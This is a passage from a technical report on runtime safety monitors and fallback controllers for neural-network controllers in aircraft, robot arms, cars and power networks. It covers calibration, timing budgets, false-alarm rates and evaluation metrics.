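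The table gives results on new tasks for *SAFE*'s recurrent network, trained in the usual way and then with the temporal-difference loss. "Ranking" is how often a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful one.

| Policy and setting | Brier score: usual | Brier score: temporal-difference | Ranking: usual | Ranking: temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69% | 65% |
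| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70% | 71% |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68% | 64% |
| π₀-FAST, simulated | 0.148 | 0.163 | 86% | 85% |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 57% | 68% |
| π₀, simulated | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65% | 83% |

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also tested a simpler network on the same features and a recurrent network that received only the policy's output probabilities. Across all three models, the new loss improved the Brier score in 15 of 17 comparisons on new tasks, but the ranking in only eight. For the simpler network, it improved the Brier score in five of six settings and worsened the ranking in all six. There is therefore good evidence that the method improves the probabilities, but weaker evidence that it improves alarms.

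The simulated tasks may make the Brier scores look too good for every method, because failed runs last longer in simulation and a network that tracks time can use elapsed time to predict failure. The runs on the two real arms had fixed lengths, and the recurrent network's Brier score improved on these runs too.

The calibration did not transfer to a different robot. A predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated tasks and applied to the WidowX arm ranked runs correctly 54 percent of the time, close to guessing. Its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5.

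### Turning a health score into a probability

A designer can turn a raw score into a calibrated probability of a named event, given enough labelled runs. The output probabilities of robot policies are a good test because they describe individual movements and can be irrelevant to the task. For instance, a policy may give similar probabilities to opening and closing an empty gripper while the arm is moving, when neither choice affects the task. OpenVLA's highest output probabilities had a Brier score of 0.390 when used directly as forecasts of success on new simulated tasks. A recurrent network trained on the output probabilities with the temporal-difference loss lowered the score to 0.197.

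The version of *SAFE* that adds up values over time is harder to convert to a probability, because its score can grow throughout the run. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues regarded any rescaling as arbitrary and instead retrained the network to output a probability at each moment. On new tasks, this improved the ranking in three settings and worsened it in three, with a drop from 83 to 71 percent on the WidowX arm. But a designer with enough runs at every stage could rescale the score without being arbitrary, by fitting a separate isotonic curve for each stage. This would keep most of the original ranking within each stage.

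For the combined F-15 measure, Mladenovski's nine simulated runs are far too few to fit such a curve. An engineer would need many simulated flights, with and without damage, and a definite event to predict, such as losing control within the next ten seconds. The resulting probability would depend on how often that event occurred in the simulated flights. Suppose a low reading appears in 60 percent of flights that lose control and 5 percent of those that don't. If half the simulated flights lose control, a low reading means a 92 percent chance of losing control. If only one flight in 1,000 loses control in service, the same reading means about a 1 percent chance. Engineers can correct for this by multiplying the odds from the simulator by the overall odds of losing control in service, divided by the overall odds in the simulator. This works only if they know the rate in service and if low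 readings are as common there as in the simulator, both among flights that lose control and among those that don't.

Converting the health score to a probability can also hide what the score was measuring. A network's weights may be still because it has learned well or because, like the F-15's roll network, it never began to adapt. A curve fitted to the score alone gives both cases the same probability, which lies between their true probabilities. Adding the control error as a second input would help distinguish them. Engineers who convert the score should also keep the raw reading, since a technician looking for the fault needs to know whether the weights were moving.

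Calibration gives the designer a number that can be checked against recorded outcomes, weighed against the harm an interruption would cause, and compared across controllers. If the system needs only one fixed alarm, a conformal threshold on the raw health score bounds the false alarm rate using a few dozen successful runs and no failures.

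## Connecting the score to a fallback controller

An alarm prevents an accident only if it leads to a response in time. The usual response is to hand control to a simpler controller, but the handover has its own risks.

### The runtime-assurance pattern

In runtime assurance, also called the Simplex architecture, a switch normally passes the learned controller's commands to the aircraft or robot. A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs, internal values or outputs, or the motion of the whole system. If the monitor raises an alarm, the switch passes on the fallback controller's commands instead.

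This approach is attractive because engineers don't have to prove that the network behaves well in every situation. They have to show instead that the monitor detects bad behaviour in time and that the fallback can deal with it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On the F-15 they could, because the aircraft already had conventional control laws. A network that finds a runway's centre line in camera images may have no simple substitute, and would then need a cruder fallback. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) suggests fallbacks that range from dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

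### A timing budget

The alarm has to come while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 12.2 metres (40 feet) of the centre line, one of the limits that He and colleagues tried in simulation. If a fault turns the aircraft 10 degrees away from the line at 10 metres per second, it drifts sideways at 10 × sin 10°, or 1.74 metres per second.

| Step | What happens | Time | Sideways drift |
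|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera takes an image and the network processes it | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| Deciding | The monitor waits for five bad readings, at ten a second | 0.5 s | 0.9 m |
| Switching | The fallback takes over and the brakes engage | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Recovering | The aircraft brakes to a stop at 2 m/s² | 5.0 s | 4.3 m |
| Total | | 6.0 s | 6.1 m |

The fallback can keep the aircraft within the limit only if the fault begins less than 6.1 metres from the centre line. Most of the drift happens during braking, so a faster computer would reduce it only slightly. Taxiing at half the speed would reduce the total drift to about 2 metres.

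A budget like this also shows whether an alarm rule is fast enough. One rule from He and colleagues raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. At 10 metres per second, the aircraft would drift 17 metres before the alarm. At 5 metres per second, it would drift about 10 metres by the time it stopped, which is within the limit if it started near the line. The robot policy LM-X gave an average warning of 1.54 seconds, which would be enough time to stop many robot arms but not this aircraft.

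### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier calibration example, 2 percent of 10,000 runs failed, the monitor raised an alarm on 5 percent of the successful runs, and only about one alarm in five was correct. Catching 80 percent of the failures instead of 60 percent raises that share only slightly. The monitor then catches 160 failures and misses 40, but it still raises 490 false alarms, so only about one in four of its 650 alarms is correct.

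Catching every failure would raise the share of real alarms to only 29 percent. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1.6 percent. The share falls as the learned controller improves. If only 0.2 percent of runs would fail, the same monitor would catch 16 failures and raise 499 false alarms, so about 3 percent of its alarms would be real.

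Every false alarm interrupts the task, and an aircraft that stops on a runway for no reason can endanger others. People who have seen three false alarms for every real one may also respond more slowly to the next alarm or turn the monitor off.

Switching to the fallback can also cause failures. Suppose the monitor catches 80 percent of failures and switches unnecessarily in 5 percent of the other runs. Suppose also that the fallback saves 90 percent of the runs in which the monitor catches a failure, but 5 percent of unnecessary switches cause one. If the learned controller alone would fail in 200 of 10,000 runs, the system prevents 144 failures and causes about 25, which is a large improvement. If it would fail in only 20, the system prevents about 14 and still causes about 25, so this more reliable controller would be safer without the monitor and fallback.

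### Persistence, hysteresis and the return

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by waiting for several bad readings in a row. If each reading in a healthy run has a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and the readings are independent, the chance that three particular consecutive readings all cross it is about one in 8,000. Successive readings are usually similar, so the real benefit is smaller. Waiting also uses up part of the time budget.

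Hysteresis uses one threshold to raise the alarm and a lower one to clear it. With a single threshold of 0.5, a score that wavers between 0.49 and 0.51 would make the switch flip back and forth, with a jolt each time. The heading rule from He and colleagues uses hysteresis, since the error must exceed 10 degrees to count as a problem but fall to 8 degrees to count as resolved.

Returning control to the network needs care because the fallback changes the network's inputs. If the fallback steers a car away from a confusing patch of road, the score will recover even though nobody has fixed the network. The network may then steer back to the same patch and set off the alarm again. A designer can set a minimum time in fallback, limit the number of returns, or require a person's approval. *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues,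 2004) describes a monitor for the F-15 under which only the pilot could re-engage the experimental control laws, and only if the monitor found no problems.

### The F-15's safety monitor

The F-15's neural network ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers' main concern was a hardover, in which a fault sends a command to an extreme and keeps it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes two monitors that could return the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

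One monitor had fixed limits on measurements such as acceleration and rotation rate. In a simulated pitch hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, it never triggered, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which checks the network's command before the aircraft has responded to it. The limiter puts a moving window around the command. Napolitano and colleagues give this rule for the upper boundary:

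new upper boundary = the smaller of (command + Δ) and (old upper boundary + *R* × time step)

Here Δ is the distance from the command to the boundary when the window is centred, and *R* is the fastest rate at which the boundary can rise. The lower boundary works the same way in the other direction. The command can change at any rate inside the window, but if it keeps moving in one direction it reaches the boundary. The limiter then holds it there, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the boundary after 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. A fixed outer limit catches commands that grow too slowly to reach the moving boundary.

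Before a failure, Δ for pitch was 52 degrees per second squared, and *R* allowed the boundary to rise by 1 unit per second. If a fault made the command jump from 0 to 250, the limiter would pass on only about 52 until it disengaged the network a tenth of a second later. In the simulated pitch hardover, the limiter kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with a failed canard, the acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of its design limit.

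Bosworth lists the window size, drift rate, persistence time and outer limits as tunable settings. A tight window suits a healthy aircraft, but a network compensating for a jammed control surface has to make large, rapid corrections. Larson and colleagues therefore let the window move faster for three seconds after a failure, then changed the rate again. This was possible because the flight computer created the failures itself, whereas with real damage the system would first have to detect the failure.

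The tests also made conditions for the fallback easier than they would be in service. In the design by Napolitano and colleagues, switching back to the conventional control laws also removed the simulated failure. If the stabilator were actually jammed, the pilot would return to control laws designed for an undamaged aircraft and lose any help the network was providing.

The handover can jolt the aircraft, because the network's correction disappears. The pilots wanted the jolt to stay within 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically. In a piloted simulator test without a failure, the jolt was at most 0.08 g sideways and too small to register vertically. However, the network's corrections are small on a healthy aircraft, so this test is weak evidence of how large the jolt would be after damage.

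In some simulations of the largest failures, the floating limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as the network engaged. Larson and colleagues solved this by replacing the preprogrammed stick movements with recorded ones from pilots, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. Larson and colleagues do not report how often the monitors disengaged the network in flight, or why, so the false alarm rate there is unknown.

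### Slowing down before stopping

The system can also respond with measures short of a full switch. The floating limiter restricts the network's authority and stops its learning before it disengages anything. Napolitano and colleagues also proposed a cautionary limit that would remove the simulated failure but leave the network engaged. Where a vehicle can safely slow down, slowing is often the most useful intermediate step because it increases the timing budget.

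Cofer's 2020 demonstration used this approach for an aircraft that taxied with the help of a neural network. The network estimated the position of the centre line from camera images, and three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line independently:

- a GPS monitor, which was the preferred source
- a conventional computer-vision monitor, for when GPS was unavailable or less accurate
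- an inertial monitor, which calculated position from measured acceleration when neither of the others was available

The system had three commands: normal, slow and halt. It based its decision on both where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest, so the decision accounted for stopping distance. Slowing down shortened that distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

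Cofer used a separate confidence monitor to decide when the aircraft could recover from a slow or halt command. The monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. In this role, a false alarm delays the return to normal speed, which is usually less disruptive than an unnecessary stop.

To provoke errors, the demonstration ran one network, trained only on morning images, at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration was not a statistical test, and Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rate of false alarms.

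### Switching when an ensemble disagrees

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses ensemble disagreement to control the switch directly. Networks that imitated demonstrations controlled a simulated robot arm handling laboratory glassware, with a rule-based program as the fallback. The robot issued 50 commands a second. The program took over if, for more than two components of the command, the networks' disagreement was unusually high in eight of the last nine or ten readings.

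The persistence rule made a large difference. Jones and colleagues measured alarms by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. When one to three high readings triggered an alarm, the F1 score was 0.67 on every task, the same as an alarm on every run would get if half the runs failed. Requiring eight high readings raised the score to between 0.87 and 0.91. Eight readings take about 0.15 seconds, during which a dropped vial falls about 11 centimetres, so the rule can't prevent damage from a sudden slip.

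The table shows how often the robot completed each task, in 300 runs per setting. The percentiles come from disagreement in successful runs, and a lower percentile makes the switch more sensitive.

| Task | One network | Ten networks, no switch | Switch at 90th percentile | Switch at 95th percentile | Switch at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 75.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
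| Picking and placing | 67.7% | 69.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% |
| Inserting a vial in a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 58.0% |

Switching improved success on every task, but Jones and colleagues do not report how often the rule-based program succeeds on its own. If the program alone could complete 97 percent of the placing runs, the gain would come from the program and not from well-timed alarms. A comparison with switching at random moments would also be useful.

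A robot can also complete its task and still cause damage. Jones and colleagues counted a safety violation whenever the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. On the lifting task, some switches came at a bad moment and the program tipped the object over. On the insertion task, switching did not reduce violations. Sometimes a vial sat badly in the rack without causing enough disagreement to trigger an alarm, and the program couldn't put a toppled vial back.

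Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applied a similar idea to a simulated local power network. A learned controller set the output of generators, batteries and other equipment each hour. Another group of networks predicted the total future reward, after penalties for unsafe voltages and overloaded lines. If their predictions disagreed too much, an optimisation program chose the settings for that hour instead. The system chose between the controller and the program afresh each hour, without hysteresis.

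Zhang set the threshold using cases in which the learned controller was known to perform badly. With a threshold meant to miss 10 percent of such cases, the system used the fallback in 75.8 percent of test episodes and removed 94.0 percent of the excess penalties. With a threshold meant to miss 20 percent, it used the fallback in 61.5 percent of episodes and removed 88.0 percent. As a rough comparison, using the fallback in a random 61.5 percent of episodes would remove about 61.5 percent of the excess if the fallback eliminated the excess whenever it was used. The score therefore seems to identify harmful episodes better than random selection would, but the system still uses the fallback in most episodes under these unusual conditions.

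Zhang also compared the disagreement score with simpler measures of familiarity. These detected unusual episodes almost as well, but their correlations with the resulting loss of reward were between −0.22 and −0.16, compared with 0.61 for the disagreement score. A familiarity score could therefore have triggered the fallback in many episodes that the learned controller was handling well.

### Predicting whether the fallback can still recover

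Disagreement between networks doesn't measure how much time remains to switch to the fallback. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) bases the switch on a safety value, which estimates how close the system will come to danger if the fallback takes over. A positive value means the fallback should be able to keep the system safe.

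A network learns this value and may overestimate it. Tabbara and colleagues therefore ran the fallback from 10,000 simulated states, compared the predicted values with the actual ones, and used conformal prediction to set a correction. The fallback takes over when

predicted value after the next normal command − correction ≤ 0

If the predicted value is 1.5 and the correction is 1.04, the corrected value is 0.46 and the normal controller continues. If the correction is 2.37, the corrected value is −0.87 and the fallback takes over. The normal controller resumes as soon as the corrected value is positive again, so this rule has no hysteresis either.

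In the test, a simulated car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The normal controller was a simple program that did not try to avoid them, and it crashed or left the road in 46 percent of 50 trials. Each of five separately trained fallbacks, with its own safety value, reduced this rate to between 2 and 22 percent. A combination that always used the fallback with the highest corrected value had a rate of 4 percent, which is one more trial than the best single fallback.

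The fallback with the largest correction, 2.37, had the worst result, even though a larger correction makes the switch happen earlier, which should be safer. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the fallbacks trained mostly in situations where danger was close, so an early switch put them in situations they had rarely seen. The large correction also means that this fallback's safety value was often far too optimistic, so the fallback may have performed poorly whenever it took over. Both explanations are possible because the fallback was a neural network, and using one gives up one of the main advantages of the Simplex pattern.

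### Confidence scores and physical measurements

Basing the switch on measured physical state makes the evidence easier to check. Engineers can test a limit on speed or distance with ordinary methods, and the limit still works when every network in an ensemble outputs the same wrong command. However, the alarm comes only once the system is in trouble or visibly heading for it. The F-15's fixed 6 g limit, for example, was accurate but triggered far too late.

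Physical monitors raise false alarms too. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that calculates upper and lower bounds on the system's state. These bounds are guaranteed to contain the true state if the model and the assumed noise limits are correct. For example, if a car must stay at least 10 metres behind the one in front, bounds of 12 and 15 metres on the gap show that it is safe. If the bounds are 8 and 15 metres, the monitor can't confirm that the car is safe, even though the true gap may be 13 metres.

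A confidence score can warn earlier than a physical limit, for instance when fog covers the camera but the aircraft is still on the centre line. However, it may miss an error that the networks share, as with the badly placed vial, and it can react to harmless changes. A physical limit may be enough for a vehicle that can stop within its sensors' range. A score is more valuable where recovery is slow or where nobody can measure the danger directly.

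There is a good case for using both, with a milder response to the less certain signal. Napolitano and colleagues found that any of their 36 initial signals could be the first to reveal a problem. In one simulated failure, the network's output triggered the alarm while the sum of its weights did not, and in another the reverse happened. To make the monitor easier to validate, they reduced the set to three network outputs and three measurements of how far the aircraft's rotation differed from the pilot's command.

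In the earlier example with 650 alarms, the vehicle could slow down at each alarm and stop only if a physical measurement confirmed the problem. If the measurement confirmed 95 percent of the real alarms and 10 percent of the false ones, the vehicle would stop 201 times, and 152 of those stops, or about three in four, would be justified. For the other eight real alarms, the vehicle would slow down but not stop. The vehicle should also stop if the measurement shows a problem when the score has raised no alarm, since this may catch some of the 40 failures that the score misses.

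## Testing the score before relying on it

The calculations in the previous section used assumed detection and false alarm rates for the monitor. Engineers have to measure those rates, and the results hold only for the kinds of failure and the conditions tested.

### Five stages, from recordings to limited authority

Engineers first run the controller and the score on recorded sensor data and count the alarms. This is quick, can't hurt anyone, and exposes programming errors, scores that barely change, and alarms that go off constantly in normal operation. All recordings from one place should go into the same subset of the data. Dario and colleagues divided their landing images by runway because a random split would have put near-copies of the training images in the validation set. Recordings can't show what follows a bad command, since the next stored image is the same whatever the controller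 does. They also contain few failures, especially if people were driving.

Simulation runs the controller in a closed loop and lets engineers inject faults, such as a frozen camera or a jammed control surface. Jacklin and colleagues recommend using the simplest simulation as much as possible and moving only promising designs to more detailed ones. But the simplest simulations can't represent every fault. A linear model, for example, can't represent a stuck rudder, which adds a constant offset. Jacklin and colleagues also describe a search tool, RASCLE, that changes the simulated conditions in whichever direction reduces stability fastest. It finds unstable regions in few runs, but it can't show how often failures would occur in service because it deliberately selects bad conditions.

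*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) compared the same simulated drives with and without a monitor. A neural network drove a car until the car crashed or arrived. The software then replayed the drive with a monitor that measured distances by laser. It recorded the monitor's alarms throughout but enabled the emergency brake only in the last two seconds before the original crash, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The method can't reveal crashes that the monitor causes, such as when a car brakes for no reason and another hits it from behind.

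In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the score runs on the computer the vehicle will carry. Jacklin and colleagues point out that computers handle exceptions differently and have different numerical routines. Connecting a real aircraft, or a ground rig built from its parts, adds real actuators, wiring and sensor noise. These tests show whether the score arrives on time and whether the switch works when a component fails. The outside world is still simulated, so a camera-based score may receive cleaner images than it will in service. The tests run in real time, so 3,000 five-minute runs take 250 hours.

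The next stage is silent operation, in which the vehicle records the score but nothing acts on it. This measures the false alarm rate in real weather, dirt and traffic. For example, after 300 hours without a false alarm, developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100 hours. Bensalem and colleagues also recommend estimating reliability from data recorded in operation, because developers can't foresee every condition. But failures are rare at this stage, and if a safety driver takes over early, the recording doesn't show how the run would have ended. If another controller is driving and the network's commands are also only recorded, the test is no longer closed-loop.

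Finally, engineers let the score trigger limited actions, such as slowing the vehicle or handing over control, but only at low speed, on a closed site or with a pilot ready to intervene. This stage shows how real alarms affect passengers, operators and surrounding traffic, but it is too short to measure rare failures. Because a few weeks of good results could be due to chance, engineers should decide beforehand which results would justify relaxing these limits and which would return the score to an earlier stage of testing.

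### Why a good ranking can add little safety

Papers on confidence scores often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the ranking percentage from earlier sections written as a fraction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC averages over every alarm threshold, including many that no operator would accept. Suppose two monitors each have an AUROC of 0.9. The first ranks 80 percent of failures above every healthy run and scatters the rest randomly among them. The second ranks every failure above 90 percent of healthy runs but below the remaining 10 percent. If the operator will accept false alarms on at most 5 percent of healthy runs, the first monitor catches 81 percent of failures and the second catches none.

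Even a monitor with a very high AUROC can miss many failures at the low false alarm rates needed when failures are rare. Valentin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for their runway monitor on an artificial dataset. If a monitor with that AUROC has scores that follow two normal curves of equal width, one for healthy runs and one for failures, it catches 80 percent of failures at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 56 percent at a rate of 1 percent, and 27 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

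Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs would fail and the designer chooses the 1 percent false-alarm rate. The monitor catches about 11 failures and raises about 100 false alarms. If 60 percent of the correct alarms come early enough, and the fallback then saves 90 percent of those runs, the system prevents about six failures. If 5 percent of unnecessary switches cause a failure, as in the earlier example, the false alarms cause about five new failures, so the total falls only from 20 to about 19.

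The AUROC also depends on which failures are in the test. If nine in ten test failures involve a covered lens, and the score always ranks those as most alarming but ranks the others no better than chance, its AUROC is still 0.95.

The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is more informative because it describes one usable threshold. A low false alarm rate can still mean frequent alarms, depending on what it is a rate of. Terrosi and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.006 for their most trained network in the lightest traffic. This is a share of simulation steps, and the simulation ran ten steps a second, so a step with a false alarm occurred about every 17 seconds on average. There would be fewer separate interruptions if those steps came in clusters.

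Average warning time is less useful than the share of failures with enough warning, partly because the average usually leaves out failures the monitor missed. Suppose one monitor warns 20 seconds before two of ten failures, while another warns 7 seconds before nine of the ten. The first has the longer average warning time. But the aircraft in the earlier taxiing example needs 5.4 seconds after the alarm to switch and stop, so the first monitor gives enough warning of two failures and the second of nine.

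The test's rules can also penalise early warnings. Terrosi and colleagues counted every alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, so if a monitor started warning four seconds ahead, its first two seconds of alarms would have counted as false.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that describe the whole system:

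- Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the hazard that remains with the monitor in place.
- Availability cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

The simplest version treats each image as a separate case. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer, and availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the answer. Dividing by the network's own results gives the familiar rates:

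detection rate = safety gain / share of images the network gets wrong

false alarm rate = availability cost / share of images the network gets right

The fuller version adds up the consequences of each prediction, and it can give a very different result. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake when a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing parts of the image. In a frame-by-frame count, the monitor caught 76 percent of the pedestrian detector's errors and reduced availability by only 6.5 percent. In a count of accidents and driving time, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced driving time by 80 percent.

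Much of the difference in availability arose because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the 220-frame run. If each frame had an independent 6.5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the first would come after about 15 frames. The accident figures are based on only about eight crashes, so the figure of "half" is very uncertain.

A drone experiment by Guerin and colleagues shows that rejecting a correct answer can be dangerous. A network looked for emergency landing areas in city images, and a monitor rejected areas that seemed to contain a road or building. If no area remained, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 81 percent of the hazard when the researchers counted each area separately, but about a third when they compared the places where the drone would actually land. In some cases the monitor made the landing less safe because it had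 rejected a good area and left only worse ones.

How useful these measures are depends on how harm is defined. For example, if all errors count equally, misreading a 30 sign as 20 counts as much as misreading a stop sign as 30. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also uses the three measures, to evaluate a monitor for a car's perception system.

### What three runway monitors caught and missed

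In their 2026 experiment, Dario and colleagues applied the image-by-image version to a network that finds the runway during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was less than 70 percent of the area the two boxes covered together.

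They placed three monitors in series, one from each of their categories:

- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
- The familiarity monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
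- The error monitor stored the ranges of values in the network's last layer when its detections were correct, and rejected detections with values outside those ranges.

The table shows the results as percentages of all 2,212 images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Familiarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
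| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Domain and familiarity | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| Domain and error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Familiarity and error | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the three monitors caught about 215 of the network's 447 errors, missed 232 and rejected correct results on 688 images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since each added monitor caught more errors. Their overlap was close to what chance would produce, because they caught 48 percent of the errors together and would have caught 51 percent if they had caught errors independently.

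The monitors look less effective when compared with random rejection. Together, they rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The error rate among the accepted images was 17.7 percent, only slightly below the original 20.2 percent. The error monitor did best, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 11 percent of the images. The familiarity monitor also caught 20 percent of the errors but rejected 19 percent of the images, so it was hardly better than chance.

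This comparison undervalues the domain monitor, because a designer may want to reject an image from outside the stated conditions even if the network's output is correct.

Dario and colleagues then altered the same images in five ways, each at three severities. The changes didn't affect the recorded position or attitude, so the domain monitor had nothing to detect, and the team tested only the other two monitors. Each cell in the last three columns gives the percentages of images in which an error was caught, an error was missed, and a correct result was rejected, in that order.

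| Change to the images | Network wrong | Familiarity monitor | Error monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1 | 23.8 / 4.3 / 57.2 | 6.6 / 21.5 / 8.5 | 24.8 / 3.3 / 58.9 |
| Brightness, medium | 45.1 | 44.6 / 0.5 / 53.7 | 12.8 / 32.3 / 9.0 | 44.7 / 0.5 / 53.9 |
| Brightness, large | 60.5 | 60.5 / 0.0 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 40.1 / 9.8 | 60.5 / 0.0 / 39.5 |
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6 | 7.3 / 17.3 / 26.7 | 5.5 / 19.2 / 8.2 | 10.5 / 14.1 / 31.7 |
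| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 / 0.0 / 57.9 | 9.4 / 32.7 / 11.6 | 42.1 / 0.0 / 57.9 |
| Defocus blur, large | 61.6 | 61.6 / 0.0 / 38.4 | 13.0 / 48.6 / 15.4 | 61.6 / 0.0 / 38.4 |
| Fog, small | 24.2 | 8.9 / 15.3 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 19.2 / 7.6 | 11.5 / 12.6 / 35.1 |
| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 / 6.2 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 20.4 / 8.6 | 21.1 / 5.0 / 60.2 |
| Fog, large | 29.3 | 28.1 / 1.2 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 21.3 / 9.0 | 28.4 / 0.9 / 67.2 |
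| Frosted blur, small | 27.2 | 5.2 / 22.0 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 22.3 / 9.2 | 8.9 / 18.4 / 21.8 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 / 32.7 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 32.6 / 10.8 | 11.2 / 27.5 / 21.4 |
| Frosted blur, large | 40.7 | 28.4 / 12.4 / 43.3 | 8.3 / 32.4 / 10.4 | 30.6 / 10.1 / 46.0 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9 | 31.9 / 0.0 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 28.0 / 11.4 | 31.9 / 0.0 / 67.9 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0 | 60.0 / 0.0 / 40.0 | 3.7 / 56.3 / 14.6 | 60.0 / 0.0 / 40.0 |
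| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6 | 81.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 76.9 / 8.5 | 81.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 |

The familiarity monitor missed no errors in six of the 15 settings, but it rejected every image in five of those and 99.8 percent in the sixth. Rejecting nearly every image is sensible in heavy noise, when the network is wrong four times in five. But the monitor also rejected 79 percent of images in medium fog, which is too many given that the network's error rate had risen only from 20 to 26 percent.

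Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the familiarity monitor rejected 19 percent of images, the same share as for unaltered ones. It caught 16 percent of the errors, slightly fewer than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. Adding the error monitor raised the share of errors caught to 29 percent.

Dario and colleagues consider rejecting many altered images acceptable because such conditions are fairly rare, though fog is common at some airports. They also conclude that the availability levels in their experiment are too low for safety-critical use.

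### Detecting unfamiliar inputs instead of errors

As described earlier, Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss many of a network's errors. In their brightening test, the network was 93.7 percent accurate on the original photographs and 55.2 percent accurate on strongly brightened ones. Suppose a test contains 1,000 of each. A perfect detector would reject all the brightened photographs and accept all the originals, so it would catch 448 errors, miss 63 and reject 552 correct answers. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images would be 1, even though more than half of the answers it rejected were correct.

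The choice of test can also change which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of dataset and network. A monitor that stores ranges of internal values, similar to Dario and colleagues' error monitor, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who tested only for recognising unfamiliar images could therefore reject the monitor that catches the most errors.

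Guérin and colleagues also tested a simple improvement that follows from judging monitors by the errors they catch. Before building the monitor, they removed the training images that the network misclassified. The share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 percent on average, and the share of rejections that were correct barely changed.

A score's performance on one kind of unfamiliar input may not predict its performance on another. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on distance in the network's features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. In larger networks, keeping only the features that best separated one unfamiliar dataset from the training data improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection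 of others. Testers should therefore reserve some kinds of disturbance for testing after the design is final.

Familiarity tests are still useful when nobody can establish the right answer in operation, because unfamiliarity may then be the only warning sign. But where engineers have labelled data, they can count the errors directly.

### How many tests are enough

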